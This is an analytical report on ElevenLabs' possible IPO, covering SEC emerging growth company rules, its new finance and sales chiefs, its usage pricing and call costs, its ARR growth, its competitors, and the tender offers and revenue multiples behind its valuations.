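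| Yearly growth in ARR (assumed) | 2027 revenue (calculated) | 2028 revenue (calculated) | Above $1.235 billion in 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.78 billion | $0.98 billion | No |
| 40% | $0.83 billion | $1.17 billion | No |
| 60% | $0.89 billion | $1.43 billion | Yes |
| 80% | $0.95 billion | $1.71 billion | Yes |
| 100% | $1.01 billion | $2.02 billion | Yes |

ElevenLabs would cross the present ceiling in 2028 if it grew by more than about 45% a year, and it has recently grown faster than that. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer*, put annualised revenue at over $600 million in July. A rise from there to $700 million in four months equals annual growth of roughly 59%. Both revenue figures are round and come from different sources, so the true growth rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

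The ceiling will probably have risen by then, too. The law adjusts it for inflation every five years, most recently in 2022, so the next change is due in 2027. American consumer prices have risen by about a fifth since the end of 2021, the base for the last change, so the new ceiling will probably be around $1.5 billion. ElevenLabs would have to grow by about 65% a year to exceed that in 2028, and its recent pace would leave it just below.

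The company could also stop its 2028 revenue from counting by sending the SEC its confidential draft by 31 December 2028, when the latest complete year would still be 2027. Its ARR would have to almost triple during 2027 for it to exceed even the present ceiling that year. A company that qualifies when it submits its draft and then outgrows the ceiling keeps the reliefs until it completes the IPO or for one year, whichever is shorter. In the April example, the draft goes to the SEC between 26 December and 8 February, so submitting it a few days before New Year rather than a few days after could spare ElevenLabs from having to include audited accounts for 2026.

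Relying on this would be unwise. Large investors may want to see three years anyway, and if the company missed the deadline and 2026 had not been audited to the right standard, it would lose months. Auditing 2026 properly would guard against both problems at a small cost for a company this size.

The reliefs would not last long after listing. A company loses them at the end of the year in which it becomes a "large accelerated filer", which the SEC defines as a company that has been reporting for at least a year, has filed an annual report and has at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors. If ElevenLabs listed in April 2029 at roughly its current valuation, it would lose the reliefs at the end of 2030. Its auditor would first have to attest to its controls in the report for 2030, the same year as if it had never been an emerging growth company.

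### What the SEC wants to change

These requirements could change by 2029. In May 2026, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* proposed replacing the current overlapping filer categories with two main ones. Only companies with at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors for two consecutive years would face the full requirements, and no company would face them in its first five years of reporting, regardless of size.

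Under that rule, ElevenLabs would need only two audited years in its prospectus, whatever its revenue. An auditor would first have to attest to its internal controls in the annual report for 2034, four years later than under the present rules. Its managers would still have to assess the controls themselves.

The SEC reasons that the burden of being public keeps companies private. The number of companies filing its domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. Others think the proposal goes much too far. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but points out that Congress meant the lighter rules as a temporary on-ramp that companies would have to leave at definite points. The proposal would make those rules the default for about 81% of the companies the SEC analysed, and many would never have to leave them.

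That objection matters less for ElevenLabs, which at $22 billion would probably join the stricter group after five years. The difficulty for investors would be that, during those five years, ElevenLabs could sell them shares without any auditor having attested to its controls, even though it is large and growing fast. The SEC notes that a company could volunteer for the attestation, and ElevenLabs might well do so if fund managers asked.

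By early December 2026 the SEC had not adopted the change, so the existing categories and the $1.235 billion ceiling still applied. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) noted in September that the comment periods had closed and that lawyers widely expected final rules soon.

A related proposal would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. It was still a proposal on 24 November, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which argued that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms. The SEC has also proposed less disclosure of executive pay and asked for ideas on modernising the IPO process. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026) gives 27 July as the deadline for those ideas.

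The proposed reforms generally exclude foreign private issuers, companies incorporated abroad that already have their own reporting regime, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework*. ElevenLabs would therefore benefit most if it listed its Delaware corporation. It has no reason to plan around a rule that might change again before 2029. Three years of properly audited accounts would be acceptable under either version of the rules, whereas two would be enough under the present rules only if ElevenLabs still counted as an emerging growth company.

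### The new finance and sales chiefs

ElevenLabs has already hired some of the people who would do this work. Ethan Tandowsky became chief financial officer in September 2026, days after leaving Adyen, the Dutch payments company. He had joined Adyen's finance team in 2016 and become its finance chief in 2023. Adyen (2026) announced in May that he was leaving for something outside financial technology. His job at ElevenLabs is to scale its "financial infrastructure" and decide how it invests in research, products and expansion. Staniszewski welcomed his experience as finance chief of a public company.

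Adyen listed in Amsterdam in June 2018. GlobalCapital's *Adyen gives buyers second payments IPO after iZettle pulls* described the plan for a €1 billion sale and quoted a banker on the "genuine hype" among investors, who liked a technology company that was growing fast and already produced plenty of cash. All the shares on offer came from existing shareholders, so Adyen raised no money. The offer price of €240 a share valued the company at about €7.1 billion, and the share price almost doubled on the first day.

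Tandowsky worked on that listing in the finance team, under another finance chief. He took over the top finance job in 2023. In August that year, Adyen's shares fell 39% in one day after disappointing half-year results, so he has seen first-hand how public investors treat a fast-growing company that misses their expectations.

However, his experience is mostly European. Adyen did not go through an SEC review when it listed, and it does not need an American auditor's attestation of its controls. If ElevenLabs listed in New York, he would need colleagues with experience of both.

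Ashley Kramer joined ElevenLabs as its first chief revenue officer on 2 September. ElevenLabs (2026) said she had led enterprise sales at OpenAI and would run the company's partnerships and worldwide sales. A sales chief matters to an IPO because investors want a company that can forecast its revenue. Gibson Dunn's questions for companies considering a listing include whether they have a record of predictable earnings and of meeting their forecasts, which takes several quarters to build. Kramer's job is to bring in more large customers on yearly contracts, whose revenue is easier to forecast than that from individuals who can cancel every month.

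Neither appointment proves that ElevenLabs has started preparing to list, and the company did not mention an IPO of its own when it announced them. A company this large and growing this fast needs someone to run its finances and someone to run its sales, and audited accounts also help it negotiate with lenders or private investors. ElevenLabs could do much of the work in the table's first row for those reasons alone.

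That makes it hard to take "start preparing in 2028" literally. Even as an emerging growth company, ElevenLabs would need audited accounts for 2027 to list in the first half of 2029, and Tandowsky's team will start recording that year's revenue in January. Only the work specific to a listing can sensibly wait until 2028: recruiting independent directors, upgrading the audits, practising quarterly reporting and, towards the end, choosing banks.

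Gibson Dunn's planning period of six to twelve months would then fit both of Staniszewski's recent statements. If ElevenLabs began in January 2028, it would be ready between July 2028 and January 2029, in time for his March 2029 target, and could list between mid-October 2028 and mid-June 2029. If it began in December 2028, it could list between mid-September 2029 and mid-May 2030.

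## Revenue, costs and competitors

A prospectus would include audited accounts showing ElevenLabs' revenue and profit. For now, outsiders have its price list, a few figures for annual recurring revenue (ARR) and one profit estimate, from Forbes. These show how the company makes money and roughly how fast it has grown, but outsiders largely have to guess its costs.

### What customers pay for

ElevenLabs charges mainly by use. In November 2026, its *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed its best text-to-speech model, Eleven v4, at $0.08 per 1,000 characters, or about a minute of speech. A ten-hour audiobook would cost about $48. A faster version for live conversation, v4 Turbo, costs half as much, and transcription costs $0.20 an hour. Dubbing with the newest model costs $2.20 a minute, or about $200 for a 90-minute film. Professional studios charge more than $100 a minute, according to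 Sacra.

Customers can also subscribe for between $6 and $990 a month, but the subscriptions are close to prepaid usage. The $990 plan includes 12,375 minutes of Eleven v4 speech, or $0.08 a minute, and customers on cheaper plans or no plan pay the same rate. A bigger plan mainly allows more simultaneous calls and more users. A subscriber who needs less speech next month has little reason to stay on a large plan, so this income may be less steady than subscription income usually is.

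Developers who build speech into their own products use the same models through ElevenAPI, the company's interface for programmers. *Scaling Polish innovation to the world*, an article on the Polish site XYZ, names Meta, Epic Games and Salesforce among these developers. Large organisations negotiate their own contracts. ElevenLabs advertises "significant discounts at scale" but does not publish them, so its biggest customers probably pay well below the list prices.

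Music is probably a small part of revenue. ElevenLabs cut its music prices by up to half in May and now charges $0.15 a minute for songs of up to five minutes. Sacra counts nearly 14 million songs made since August 2025. Even if every song had lasted five minutes and cost twice the current price, they would have brought in about $21 million, or 3% of the latest ARR. This estimate excludes what customers pay to license finished tracks.

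Customers can also use voices that actors have licensed to the company, including Michael Caine's. By July 2026, ElevenLabs had paid the owners of the voices more than $22 million. Sacra puts payments to musicians at $11 million.

### What one phone call costs

Suppose the customer who wanted to return a pair of shoes spends four minutes on the phone to the shop's voice agent, and the shop has already used all the minutes in its plan. The table divides the call into the parts that ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents* describes. The prices for the phone line and the language model come from *Estimate costs for AI voice and video agents*, a calculator by LiveKit, which helps developers assemble their own agents.

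| Part of the call | Who makes it | Cost of four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line | A phone company | About $0.04 |
| Turning the caller's words into text | ElevenLabs | Part of the $0.32 fee |
| Judging when to speak | ElevenLabs | Part of the $0.32 fee |
| Working out the reply | An outside language model, which the shop chooses | About $0.006 |
| Turning the reply into speech | ElevenLabs | Part of the $0.32 fee |
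| Total (calculated) | | About $0.37 |

The $0.32 is for four minutes at $0.08 each, the price of an extra minute in the voice agent version of ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*. Calls above the plan's limit on simultaneous calls cost double, so a shop whose website fails on a busy Saturday could pay $0.16 a minute for some of them. According to *How much does ElevenAgents cost?*, ElevenLabs takes 95% off for pauses longer than ten seconds, so two minutes on hold would cost less than a cent.

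ElevenLabs passes on the cost of the language model to the shop separately. The phone line is also extra, as Lucido-Balestrieri notes on the blog of CloudTalk, which sells call-centre software. LiveKit's figure for the language model is based on a cheap one, and a stronger model could cost many times more.

If the agent talks for half of each minute, its speech accounts for about $0.02 of the $0.08 at v4 Turbo's price, and live transcription adds $0.004. The other $0.056 covers the turn-taking model, the software that connects the agent to the shop's systems, and ElevenLabs' profit. Agents are therefore a better business than plain speech, but rivals also have plenty of room to undercut the price.

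ElevenLabs now sells Realtime models, which take in speech and produce speech directly, without an outside language model. In the 2025 podcast, Staniszewski described a single model of this kind as still in development. The Realtime models also cost $0.08 a minute, plus a charge for the amount of language they process. The number of minutes in each plan implies that this charge is typically about 0.4 cents a minute for the smaller version and 2.2 cents for the larger one. ElevenLabs keeps the money from that charge instead of passing it to another AI company, but has to pay for the computing.

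### How fast ARR has grown

ElevenLabs has published its ARR at irregular intervals, so the series below mixes company statements, press reports and estimates. The company's own figures come from *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation* and its May 2026 announcement of new investors (ElevenLabs, 2026). *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue* (Gülen, 2026) reported a Bloomberg interview with Staniszewski, and Enterprise DNA (2026), a data training company, summarised one with CNBC. The July figure comes from the RAISE Summit in Paris, covered in The Next Web's *ElevenLabs’ CEO on hitting ~$600m revenue and outrunning the AI labs*.

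| Date | ARR | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $200 million | ElevenLabs | Company, which had passed it "earlier this year" |
| End of 2025 | Over $330 million | Gülen | Staniszewski, in January 2026 |
| End of 2025 | $350 million | ElevenLabs | Company, in May 2026 |
| End of March 2026 | About $450 million | Enterprise DNA, Sacra | Secondary report and an estimate |
| April 2026 | Over $500 million | ElevenLabs | Company |
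| June 2026 | About $600 million | Sacra | Estimate |
| July 2026 | Near $600 million | The Next Web | Interviewer's figure, which Staniszewski did not dispute |
| September 2026 | $600 million | Stanciuc | Attributed to the company |
| November 2026 | $700 million | Stanciuc | One unnamed person, via Bloomberg |

The two figures for the end of 2025 do not necessarily conflict, since $350 million is "over $330 million". The higher one also fits the first quarter better. Enterprise DNA reports that ARR started the year at about $330 million and grew by $100 million to about $450 million, but that sum works only if ARR started at about $350 million.

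ElevenLabs' annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose from $330 million at the end of December to about $600 million at the end of June. That is an increase of $45 million a month, or about $42 million if the starting figure was $350 million. From June to November, ARR rose by $20 million a month. Monthly growth fell from about 10% to 3%.

Rounding could account for part of this. The July figure was "near" $600 million, so ARR at the end of June might have been $575 million. ARR that has "reached" $700 million might be $745 million, if people round down to the last milestone. On those assumptions, ElevenLabs's ARR started at $350 million and grew by about $38 million a month through June, then by $34 million a month. Growth in dollars would barely have slowed, but monthly percentage growth would still have fallen from almost 9% to about 5%. If the rounding went the other way, with $625 million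 in June and exactly $700 million in November, the later increase was only $15 million a month.

The date of the $600 million figure matters more. Stanciuc describes it as the figure ElevenLabs reported in September. If ARR was still $600 million at the end of September, it had not grown for three months and then grew by $50 million a month. The company was more likely still using a summer figure. The earlier estimate of 59% annual growth is just as sensitive to dates. It counts from July, and counting from June lowers it to 45%.

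Percentage growth has almost certainly slowed, which is normal as a company gets bigger. The monthly dollar increase has probably shrunk too, though by less than the drop from $45 million to $20 million suggests. A dated figure for the end of March 2027 would help show whether it has. ARR would be about $880 million by then if it grew by $45 million a month from late November, or about $780 million if it grew by $20 million a month.

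Price cuts may have contributed. In *We’ve lowered API & Agents pricing and introduced pay as you go*, Mulliner announced lower prices for developers who buy without a negotiated contract. The price of Flash, an older fast speech model, fell from $0.11 to $0.05 on one plan, and was $0.04 on the November price list. At $0.04, a customer on that plan would have to use 2.75 times as much speech to spend the original amount. The announcement also cut the price of a minute of voice agent time from $0.10 to $0.08. Lower prices reduce revenue at first, though they may eventually bring in enough extra usage to make up for it.

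Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is an imprecise measure for a business that charges by use. Suppose a publisher without a subscription spends $5,000 in November on turning its back catalogue into audiobooks. Multiplying that by twelve would add $60,000 to ARR, even if the publisher bought nothing in December. Discounts also make ARR ambiguous. During a November promotion, a customer could buy the $99 plan for $445.50 for the first year and $990 a year after that, and the company could count either amount in ARR. ElevenLabs' announcements give its total ARR without defining the term.

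### Large organisations and everyone else

Large organisations' spending with ElevenLabs has grown much more than their share of its revenue, which the company reported rose from 40% to 55% in a year. If annual recurring revenue was about $230 million in September 2025 and $600 million in September 2026, their spending more than tripled, from roughly $90 million to $330 million. Spending by everyone else, including the authors, video makers and small developers who made up the early customer base, nearly doubled, from about $140 million to $270 million.

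The 40% starting figure is a little doubtful. In September 2025 the company said it was "rapidly approaching a 50/50 revenue split" between enterprise and self-serve customers, which suggests an enterprise share closer to 45% or 48%. The company may have divided customers differently in the two statements, since a firm with 50 employees and a negotiated contract is an enterprise customer but not a large organisation. However, ElevenLabs used both "enterprise" and "large organizations" to describe the same 55% within a single month. If the starting share was 48%, the shift was about half as big as the company suggested.

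Voice agents account for much of the growth in this group. ElevenLabs (2026) said in its September post on the $22 billion valuation that the ARR of ElevenAgents, its agent platform, had more than tripled since February, but did not give the amount. If the agents' 15 million conversations a week were all three-minute phone calls at the list price, they would bring in about $187 million a year. The true number could easily be half that, because large customers get discounts and some conversations are text chats at $0.003 a message.

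On that range, agents brought in about 15% to 30% of ARR in September and would have produced about 30% to 60% of the growth since February. Large organisations must then be buying a lot besides agents, such as narration, dubbing and speech for their own software.

ElevenLabs would lose far more revenue if a large customer left than if a monthly subscriber did. According to Sacra, Revolut uses ElevenLabs' agents for support across the UK and Europe, and Klarna uses one to answer calls from American customers. Either company could decide to build its own agents.

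Nvidia, Salesforce, Santander, the Dutch telecoms company KPN and Deutsche Telekom all use ElevenLabs and invested in it this year. A customer might buy more from ElevenLabs because it owns shares in the company, and that spending could shrink once it sells them. There is no evidence that this has happened, and these large companies handle many calls, so they would have reasons to buy voice agents anyway. Investors in an IPO would still want to know how much of ElevenLabs' revenue comes from these shareholders.

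### From ARR to revenue and profit

In late 2025, Forbes estimated that ElevenLabs had taken in $193 million over the previous twelve months and made a profit of $116 million, a margin of 60%. The figures appear in a Forbes video on Dailymotion. At about the same time, the company reported annual recurring revenue of over $330 million.

The gap between Forbes's $193 million estimate and the $330 million of ARR at the end of 2025 is about what such fast growth should produce. Staniszewski said that ElevenLabs took 20 months to reach $100 million of ARR, another ten to reach $200 million and five more to reach $330 million. Counting back from December 2025 puts $200 million at the end of July 2025 and $100 million at the end of September 2024. If ARR rose in a straight line between those dates, it averaged $191 million over the twelve months to November 2025, $2 million below Forbes's estimate.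 This partly supports both numbers, though Forbes may have based its estimate on the company's ARR.

The same method gives recognised revenue of about $207 million for 2025 and about $560 million for 2026, if ARR is still $700 million at the end of December. Revenue would have grown by about 170%, compared with about 110% for ARR. Annual revenue responds late to a slowdown because it averages a whole year. Even if ARR stayed at $700 million throughout 2027, revenue would be 25% higher than in 2026. Prospectus readers would therefore need quarterly as well as annual figures.

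The profit estimate is harder to believe. Few companies keep 60% of their revenue as net profit, and Microsoft keeps a little over a third. The estimate implies that ElevenLabs had costs of only $77 million. Its staff grew from 70 to more than 330 in the year to September 2025, so it employed about 200 people on average. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would have cost $40 million, leaving $37 million for computing, outside language models, data labelling, marketing and offices. That is possible but tight for a company that trains its own models. Forbes may also have left out the value of shares given to employees, which audited accounts include as a cost.

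The evidence from 2026 is indirect. ElevenLabs had 800 staff in September and about $750,000 of ARR per employee, up from roughly $700,000 a year earlier. Payroll therefore probably takes about the same share of revenue as it did then, unless average pay has changed a lot. Other changes have probably lowered the margin. The company has cut prices, large customers need engineers to set up their agents, and The Next Web reports that ElevenLabs pays AI companies tens of millions of dollars a year for language models. ElevenLabs may well still be profitable, but a 60% margin is a poor basis for valuing it today.

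Published accounts give little information about the group's finances. The Delaware corporation that is probably the parent does not have to publish any while it is private. The British company does, and Endole's *Eleven Labs Ltd*, a profile on a business data site, summarises its accounts for 2024. The company had 22 employees, total assets of £1.31 million and net assets of about £301,000. Its turnover is missing because small British companies can leave it out of the accounts they file. Customers were already paying the group more than $100 million a year, so the British company can have held almost none of that money. It looks like a subsidiary that employs the London staff. Its accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026 and would cover a larger office, but they would not show the group's profit either.

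Audited accounts for the whole group would answer several questions that ARR cannot:

- How much revenue remains after the direct costs of computing, outside models and payments to the owners of voices. This is the gross margin, and it shows whether a growing agent business earns as much on each dollar as plain text-to-speech.
- Whether ElevenLabs counts money it merely passes on. If customers pay it $40 million a year for other companies' language models, for instance, including that would make revenue about 6% higher without adding any profit.
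- Whether any one customer brings in 10% or more of revenue, which American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose.
- How much customers have committed to spend in future years, as opposed to what they happen to be using now.
- What the company has promised to spend on computing.

### Free models and cheaper specialists

ElevenLabs' rivals compete with different parts of its business. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, gives away a version of its Qwen model that can generate speech and clone voices, and Bloomberg named it as a competitor in its report on the November interview, according to Dina. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, paying for the hardware rather than for each word.

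Suppose a publisher rents a server for $2 an hour, and it produces 20 hours of speech in that time. Each hour of speech costs $0.10, compared with $4.80 for Eleven v4. But someone has to run the system, check the output and fix it when it breaks. If that takes $100,000 of an engineer's time each year, the publisher saves money only if it produces more than about 21,000 hours of speech that year, or 2,100 ten-hour audiobooks. A small publisher would stay with ElevenLabs, while a large one could switch or use the threat of switching to get a discount. Other companies can also run the open model and sell access to it cheaply, so customers without engineers can save too.

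Specialists such as Fish Audio and Cartesia compete more directly because they also develop speech models. Sacra says companies often combine a speech model from one supplier with transcription from another. It also says ElevenLabs costs five times as much per minute as Cartesia, but that comparison is undated and may predate the price cuts. If it referred to Flash at $0.11 and Cartesia has not changed its prices, Flash now costs about 1.8 times as much as Cartesia.

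ElevenLabs has responded by selling the whole agent as one package, which gives customers less reason to shop around for the parts. Other companies also sell packages, and the table below compares four packages using the sellers' own prices. The last column adds LiveKit's rates for a phone line and a cheap language model where the price excludes them.

| Service | List price per minute | What it leaves out | Full cost per minute (calculated) |
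|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $0.080 | Phone line, language model | $0.091 |
| Speechify, Pro plan | $0.070 | Nothing | $0.070 |
| Telnyx | $0.050 | Phone line, language model | $0.061 |
| LiveKit, from separate parts | $0.048 | Nothing | $0.048 |

ElevenLabs is the most expensive of the four, at nearly twice the cost of assembling an agent through LiveKit. Speechify's *Voice agent pricing* advertises a single rate that covers everything. Telnyx, a telecoms company, rounds each call up to the next full minute. A 61-second call costs $0.10 there before extras and about $0.08 at ElevenLabs, so a business with many short calls might save nothing by switching to Telnyx. Telnyx also claims that agents built on another rival, Vapi, cost $0.12 to $0.42 a minute once all the parts are included. Telnyx has an interest in saying so, but ElevenLabs is probably not the most expensive choice on the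 market.

The price gap may matter less to a company that is replacing people. A call-centre worker paid $20 an hour costs 33 cents a minute. Using ElevenLabs would cut that by 73%, and LiveKit by 86%. A business worried about how its agent sounds to customers might pay the extra four cents, but one that handles 100 million minutes a year would pay over $4 million more at list prices and would want a discount.

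It is difficult to judge whether the extra cost buys better quality. In its September post, ElevenLabs said v4 and v4 Turbo were leading independent benchmarks, and linked to the text-to-speech ranking from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis plays listeners two recordings without naming the models, asks which they prefer and turns the votes into ratings. A model can rank first with only a small lead. On the usual scale for such ratings, listeners prefer a model with a 50-point lead about 57% of the time. Many of them would not notice the difference, especially over a phone line, which removes some of the detail in a voice. The ranking is also based on short recordings, so it does not test whether an agent interrupts callers or handles refunds correctly.

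### Suppliers that are also rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply language models for ElevenLabs' agents, and some of them also sell voice models. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, which holds spoken conversations, along with models for live translation and transcription. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers can choose how long GPT-Realtime-2 reasons before it answers. A shop could use it to handle the shoe return without buying anything from ElevenLabs. Sacra still says OpenAI has no dedicated voice product and treats audio as a sideline, but the May release makes that look out of date.

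A large lab can put pressure on ElevenLabs by raising the price of the language model that ElevenLabs' agents depend on, and by selling its own voice model cheaply because it makes money elsewhere. Switching is also getting easier. ElevenLabs designed its Realtime models to work with software written for OpenAI's voice service so that OpenAI's customers could move over without rewriting much, but this compatibility would also let them move back.

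At the RAISE Summit in July, the podcaster Jason Calacanis asked Staniszewski how ElevenLabs would survive competition from the labs whose models it pays to use. Staniszewski replied that customers can choose any language model. That choice is a good defence against a price rise, since a shop could change models and keep its agent, but it does little against a lab that sells the shop a complete voice agent.

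He also argued that ElevenLabs' advantage lies in the voice models themselves. The company focuses on better model designs rather than larger models, and more than 1,000 contractors label its audio data. That should help for as long as rivals lack similar data. But he acknowledged that some were trying to distil ElevenLabs' models by training their own on the speech it generates. This lets them copy some of the quality cheaply, without paying for the labelling, and he said only that the company had ways to slow it down.

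He also pointed to products for particular industries, a large collection of voices and connections to other companies' software. The connections may be the most durable advantage, because a bank that has spent months linking an agent to its own systems is unlikely to repeat the work to save a few cents a minute. It might still use a rival's offer to negotiate a lower price at renewal, which would reduce what ElevenLabs earns from each call.

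## How private share sales let the company wait

A listing lets a company raise money, allows its staff and early investors to sell their shares, and gives those shares a public price. ElevenLabs already gets much of this privately. Between September 2025 and September 2026, it raised more than $550 million by selling new shares, and existing holders sold another $500 million in three tender offers. The total is nearly half of the $2.2 billion that selling a tenth of the company in an IPO would raise at its September 2026 valuation. Private deals are a poorer substitute for a public price, because the company negotiates each one with a small group of investors and most holders cannot trade between deals.

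### The September 2026 tender offer, step by step

Bloomberg reported on 2 July that ElevenLabs was in early talks about letting employees sell shares at a valuation of about $22 billion, with the sale expected by September. ElevenLabs announced the finished deal at that valuation on 30 September, so the two sides had probably agreed on at least a rough price by early July.

In a tender offer, the company usually negotiates a single price with the lead investors, starting from the last deal and the growth since then, whereas in an IPO banks collect orders at different prices. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg noted that ElevenLabs's job advertisements describe its past valuations and fundraising totals as multiples of 11. The $22 billion valuation is less exact than it looks, because investors who thought the company was worth $21 billion or $23 billion would probably have agreed on $22 billion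 to keep the pattern.

Next, the company sends the offer to the people who may sell. Under American rules, they have at least 20 business days to decide. Many start-up employees hold options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed when they joined. Suppose an engineer at Quill, the invented company from earlier, has options to buy 10,000 shares at $1 each, and investors offer $12 a share. If Quill lets staff sell a fifth of their holdings, the engineer pays $2,000 for 2,000 shares, sells them for $24,000 and keeps $22,000 before tax. If staff offer more shares than the investors want, Quill would normally cut everyone's sales by the same proportion.

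Employees certainly sold shares in ElevenLabs' tender offer, and some existing investors may have too. Tech.eu's *ElevenLab’s valuation doubles to $22BN, as completes $300M employee tender offer* (2026) says that both groups sold, and so does Dina, who attributes this to the company's post. But the ElevenLabs post calls the deal an employee tender offer and mentions existing investors only as buyers. The two articles appeared within minutes of each other and may rely on the same press material, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one article alone.

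Wellington Management and T. Rowe Price were the lead buyers in the deal. Six investors bought shares for the first time: Goldman Sachs, the Swedish investment firm EQT, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the merchant bank BDT & MSD and the venture firm Sapphire Ventures. ElevenLabs also named seven existing investors that bought more, including Andreessen Horowitz, ICONIQ and Lightspeed. If those 15 investors bought all the shares, they spent an average of $20 million each.

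Sacra confirms that ElevenLabs received none of the $300 million. But the tender gave the company a higher valuation to show recruits and a way to keep staff who might otherwise leave for cash. Staniszewski told Sifted that it would help ElevenLabs hire and keep researchers while competing with larger AI companies.

A tender can also lower the company's reported profit. If investors pay staff more than the shares' estimated fair value, American accounting rules generally treat the excess as pay. A higher tender price also tends to raise the exercise price of new options, so someone who joins after the tender gains less from each option than a colleague who joined a month before it.

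### The 2025 tender and the Series D

The tender of September 2025 was a third of the size, at $100 million, and valued ElevenLabs at $6.6 billion. Sequoia Capital and ICONIQ, both existing shareholders, led it. TBPN Digest's *ElevenLabs hits $200M ARR and launches $100M tender offer at $6.6B valuation* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Staniszewski explained the sale. He said the company did not need more money for computing or expansion. He had worked at Palantir, where staff could not easily sell their shares for nearly 15 years, and he wanted ElevenLabs employees to be able to sell often enough that they would plan to stay for five or ten years.

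Only people who had worked at ElevenLabs for more than a year could sell shares, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs confirms employee share sale at $6.6BN valuation*. The company had 70 staff a year earlier, so at most about 70 current employees could qualify. If they sold the whole $100 million, they received at least $1.4 million each on average. The two founders own far more than anyone else, so if they sold, they could account for a large part of the total. If the same rule applied to the September 2026 sale, up to about 330 people qualified and the average was at least $900,000.

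ElevenLabs held another $100 million tender in between, which it announced in May 2026. It has not published a separate valuation for that one.

In its Series D of February 2026, ElevenLabs sold $500 million of new shares at an $11 billion valuation, or about 4.5% of the company. ElevenLabs (2026) reported raising $781 million in total since 2022, so this round brought in almost twice as much as the previous four combined. Sequoia led the round, and its partner Andrew Reed joined the board. ElevenLabs did not announce any board seat for the buyers in the September tender.

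The round stayed open after February. By May it had grown to more than $550 million, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs adds BlackRock, Nvidia and Jamie Foxx to $550M+ Series D* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that these investors joined the round that valued the company at $11 billion. ARR had passed $500 million by then, so investors who joined at the end paid about 22 times ARR, compared with about 33 times for those who joined at the start. Some of the late investors may have agreed terms months earlier, but the valuation did not change for three months while the business grew by more than 40%. Four or five months later, other investors paid twice as much.

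### Valuations and revenue multiples

The table lists the main deals with known valuations. The ARR for January 2025 is an estimate that assumes steady growth between the dates when ARR reached $100 million and $200 million. The other ARR figures are the latest that the company or the press had reported at the time. The last row describes talks, and ElevenLabs declined to comment on them.

| Date | Deal | Valuation | ARR | Revenue multiple (calculated) |
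|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First funding round | $9 million | – | – |
| January 2024 | Funding round | $1.1 billion | – | – |
| January 2025 | $180 million Series C | $3.3 billion | About $140 million (estimated) | About 24 |
| September 2025 | $100 million tender offer | $6.6 billion | Over $200 million | 33 |
| February 2026 | $500 million Series D | $11 billion | Over $330 million | 33 |
| September 2026 | $300 million tender offer | $22 billion | $600 million | 37 |
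| Early 2027, under early discussion | Funding round | $33 billion | $700 million in November 2026 | 47 |

If ARR was $350 million at the end of 2025, as the company later said, the February multiple was 31.

From February to September 2026, the valuation doubled and ARR rose by about 80%, so business growth explains most of the increase. The $33 billion price is 50% above September's, but reported ARR has risen by only 17% since then, so most of this increase would come from investors paying more for each dollar of revenue.

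The multiple of 47 is somewhat too high, because it divides a price for early 2027 by revenue from November 2026. If ElevenLabs keeps growing at one of its recent monthly rates, its ARR could be between $780 million and $880 million by the end of March, which would make the multiple 38 to 42. The September multiple may be too high as well, since the $600 million was probably a summer figure. If ARR had reached $660 million by the time the tender closed, investors paid 33 times ARR, the same as in the previous two deals. Even with both corrections, the new price would be the highest relative to revenue since at least the start of 2025.

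Bloomberg reported the talks on 25 November. According to Stanciuc, some investors want the round to begin before the first quarter of 2027, when the company plans to start it. That puts ElevenLabs in a strong position to negotiate, but the terms could still change or the talks could fail. The price discussed in early talks in July held until September, which is one reason to take the $33 billion figure seriously.

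### Synthesia and Mistral

Stanciuc calls the $33 billion valuation high compared with those of two other European AI companies. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, reached a $4 billion valuation in January 2026 with about $140 million in yearly revenue. Mistral, a French developer of language models, reached €21 billion in September, after its revenue passed $400 million early in the year.

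Comparing Synthesia's price from January with ElevenLabs' price for next year makes ElevenLabs look more expensive than it may be. Synthesia's multiple was about 29 in January, and ElevenLabs' was only slightly higher in February, at 31 to 33. If Synthesia's $140 million is recognised revenue for the previous year, its ARR was probably higher and its multiple lower, which would widen the gap a little.

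At an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, Mistral's September valuation was about $24 billion, or 60 times its $400 million revenue figure. (Any rate between $1.10 and $1.20 gives a multiple from 58 to 63.) But that figure was more than six months old by then, and Mistral had presumably grown. The fairest comparison uses an equally old figure for ElevenLabs, whose September valuation was 63 times its ARR of $350 million at the end of 2025.

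ElevenLabs was valued at about the same multiple of revenue as Synthesia in early 2026, and about the same as Mistral in September. At $33 billion, its multiple would probably be higher than either of theirs, though neither has a valuation from the same date. All three companies are private, so the comparison can only show whether ElevenLabs is expensive by the standards of private investors, who may all be paying too much.

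### What a buyer at $33 billion would need

Suppose an investor buys at a $33 billion valuation in early 2027 and wants a return of 20% a year for two years, until about the time Staniszewski wants the company to be ready to list. The valuation would have to reach 33 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about $47.5 billion. If investors then value the company at 20 times its ARR, ElevenLabs would need about $2.4 billion in ARR. Starting from $700 million, that means growing by 84% a year.

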